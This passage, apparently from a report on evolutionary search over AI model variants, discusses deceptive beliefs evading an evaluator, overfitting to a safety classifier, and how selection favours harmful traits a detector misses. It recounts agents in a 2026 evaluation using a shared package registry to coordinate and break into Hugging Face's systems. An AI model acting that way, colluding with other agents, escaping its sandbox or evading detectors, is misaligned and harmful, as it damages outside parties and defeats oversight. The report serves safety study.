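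Eicher then tried to improve the testing. Making the evaluator better at recognizing true value reduced deception but lowered test scores. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Only combining both changes with mutation raised true value and reduced deception while leaving test scores about the same. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three were necessary. The simulation also had no niches or archive, and its beliefs were abstract numbers, not behavior from real language models.

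Selection can sometimes preserve variety without any special mechanism. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider a lineage whose members all face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Only members that make the rewarded choice have descendants.

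A member that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time. But if the whole lineage does this, it dies out the first time the environment rewards choosing the rule, so it has only an 11% chance of surviving ten generations. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members choose the task and 20% choose the rule, even though members then succeed only 68% of the time on average.

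Varying what the tests reward can preserve both finishing the task and following the rule, but only if all members face the same uncertainty and unsuccessful members leave no descendants. A test that always rewards finishing the task removes the members that would have followed the rule. Brennan and colleagues stress that the same process can produce bad conduct if the environment rewards it.

### The cost of keeping harmful members

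An archive can show developers what can go wrong only if some of its variants behave badly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could find harmful variants and say that people should inspect the archive before using it. This inspection would take a lot of work. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a developer needs about 3,000 conversations per adapter, or about 560,000 for 187 adapters.

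Inspection also needs a test that wasn't used for selection. *EvoPref*'s safest adapter gave safe responses to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 89.7% for the standard method ORPO. But the same safety classifier graded those responses and supplied the harmlessness score during the search, so some of the improvement could come from fitting to that classifier.

Testing harmful agents can cause damage. Brennan and colleagues recount an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents received cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a package registry they could all reach and used it to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation revealed a lot about how the agents would behave, including that some refused or held back, but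 it harmed an outside company. The agents also influenced each other, so their behavior doesn't provide 1,200 independent observations.

Deleting every member found to be harmful isn't a complete solution either, because deletion is also a form of selection. If a detector catches 90 of 100 harmful members, the 10 that remain are the ones it missed. When the search replaces the deleted members with descendants of the survivors, any harmful traits they inherit will be of the kind the detector misses. The search may also refill an empty archive cell with a member similar to the one deleted.

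A developer can keep a record of a harmful member without keeping the member in the breeding population. The monitoring log recommended earlier already covers its transcripts, scores and ancestry, so the developer needs to keep its weights only if someone plans to study them under secure conditions. The search should stop using that member as a parent and mark its cell to avoid producing a replacement. The developer should also check its relatives, which may have inherited the same trait without showing it in the tests so far.
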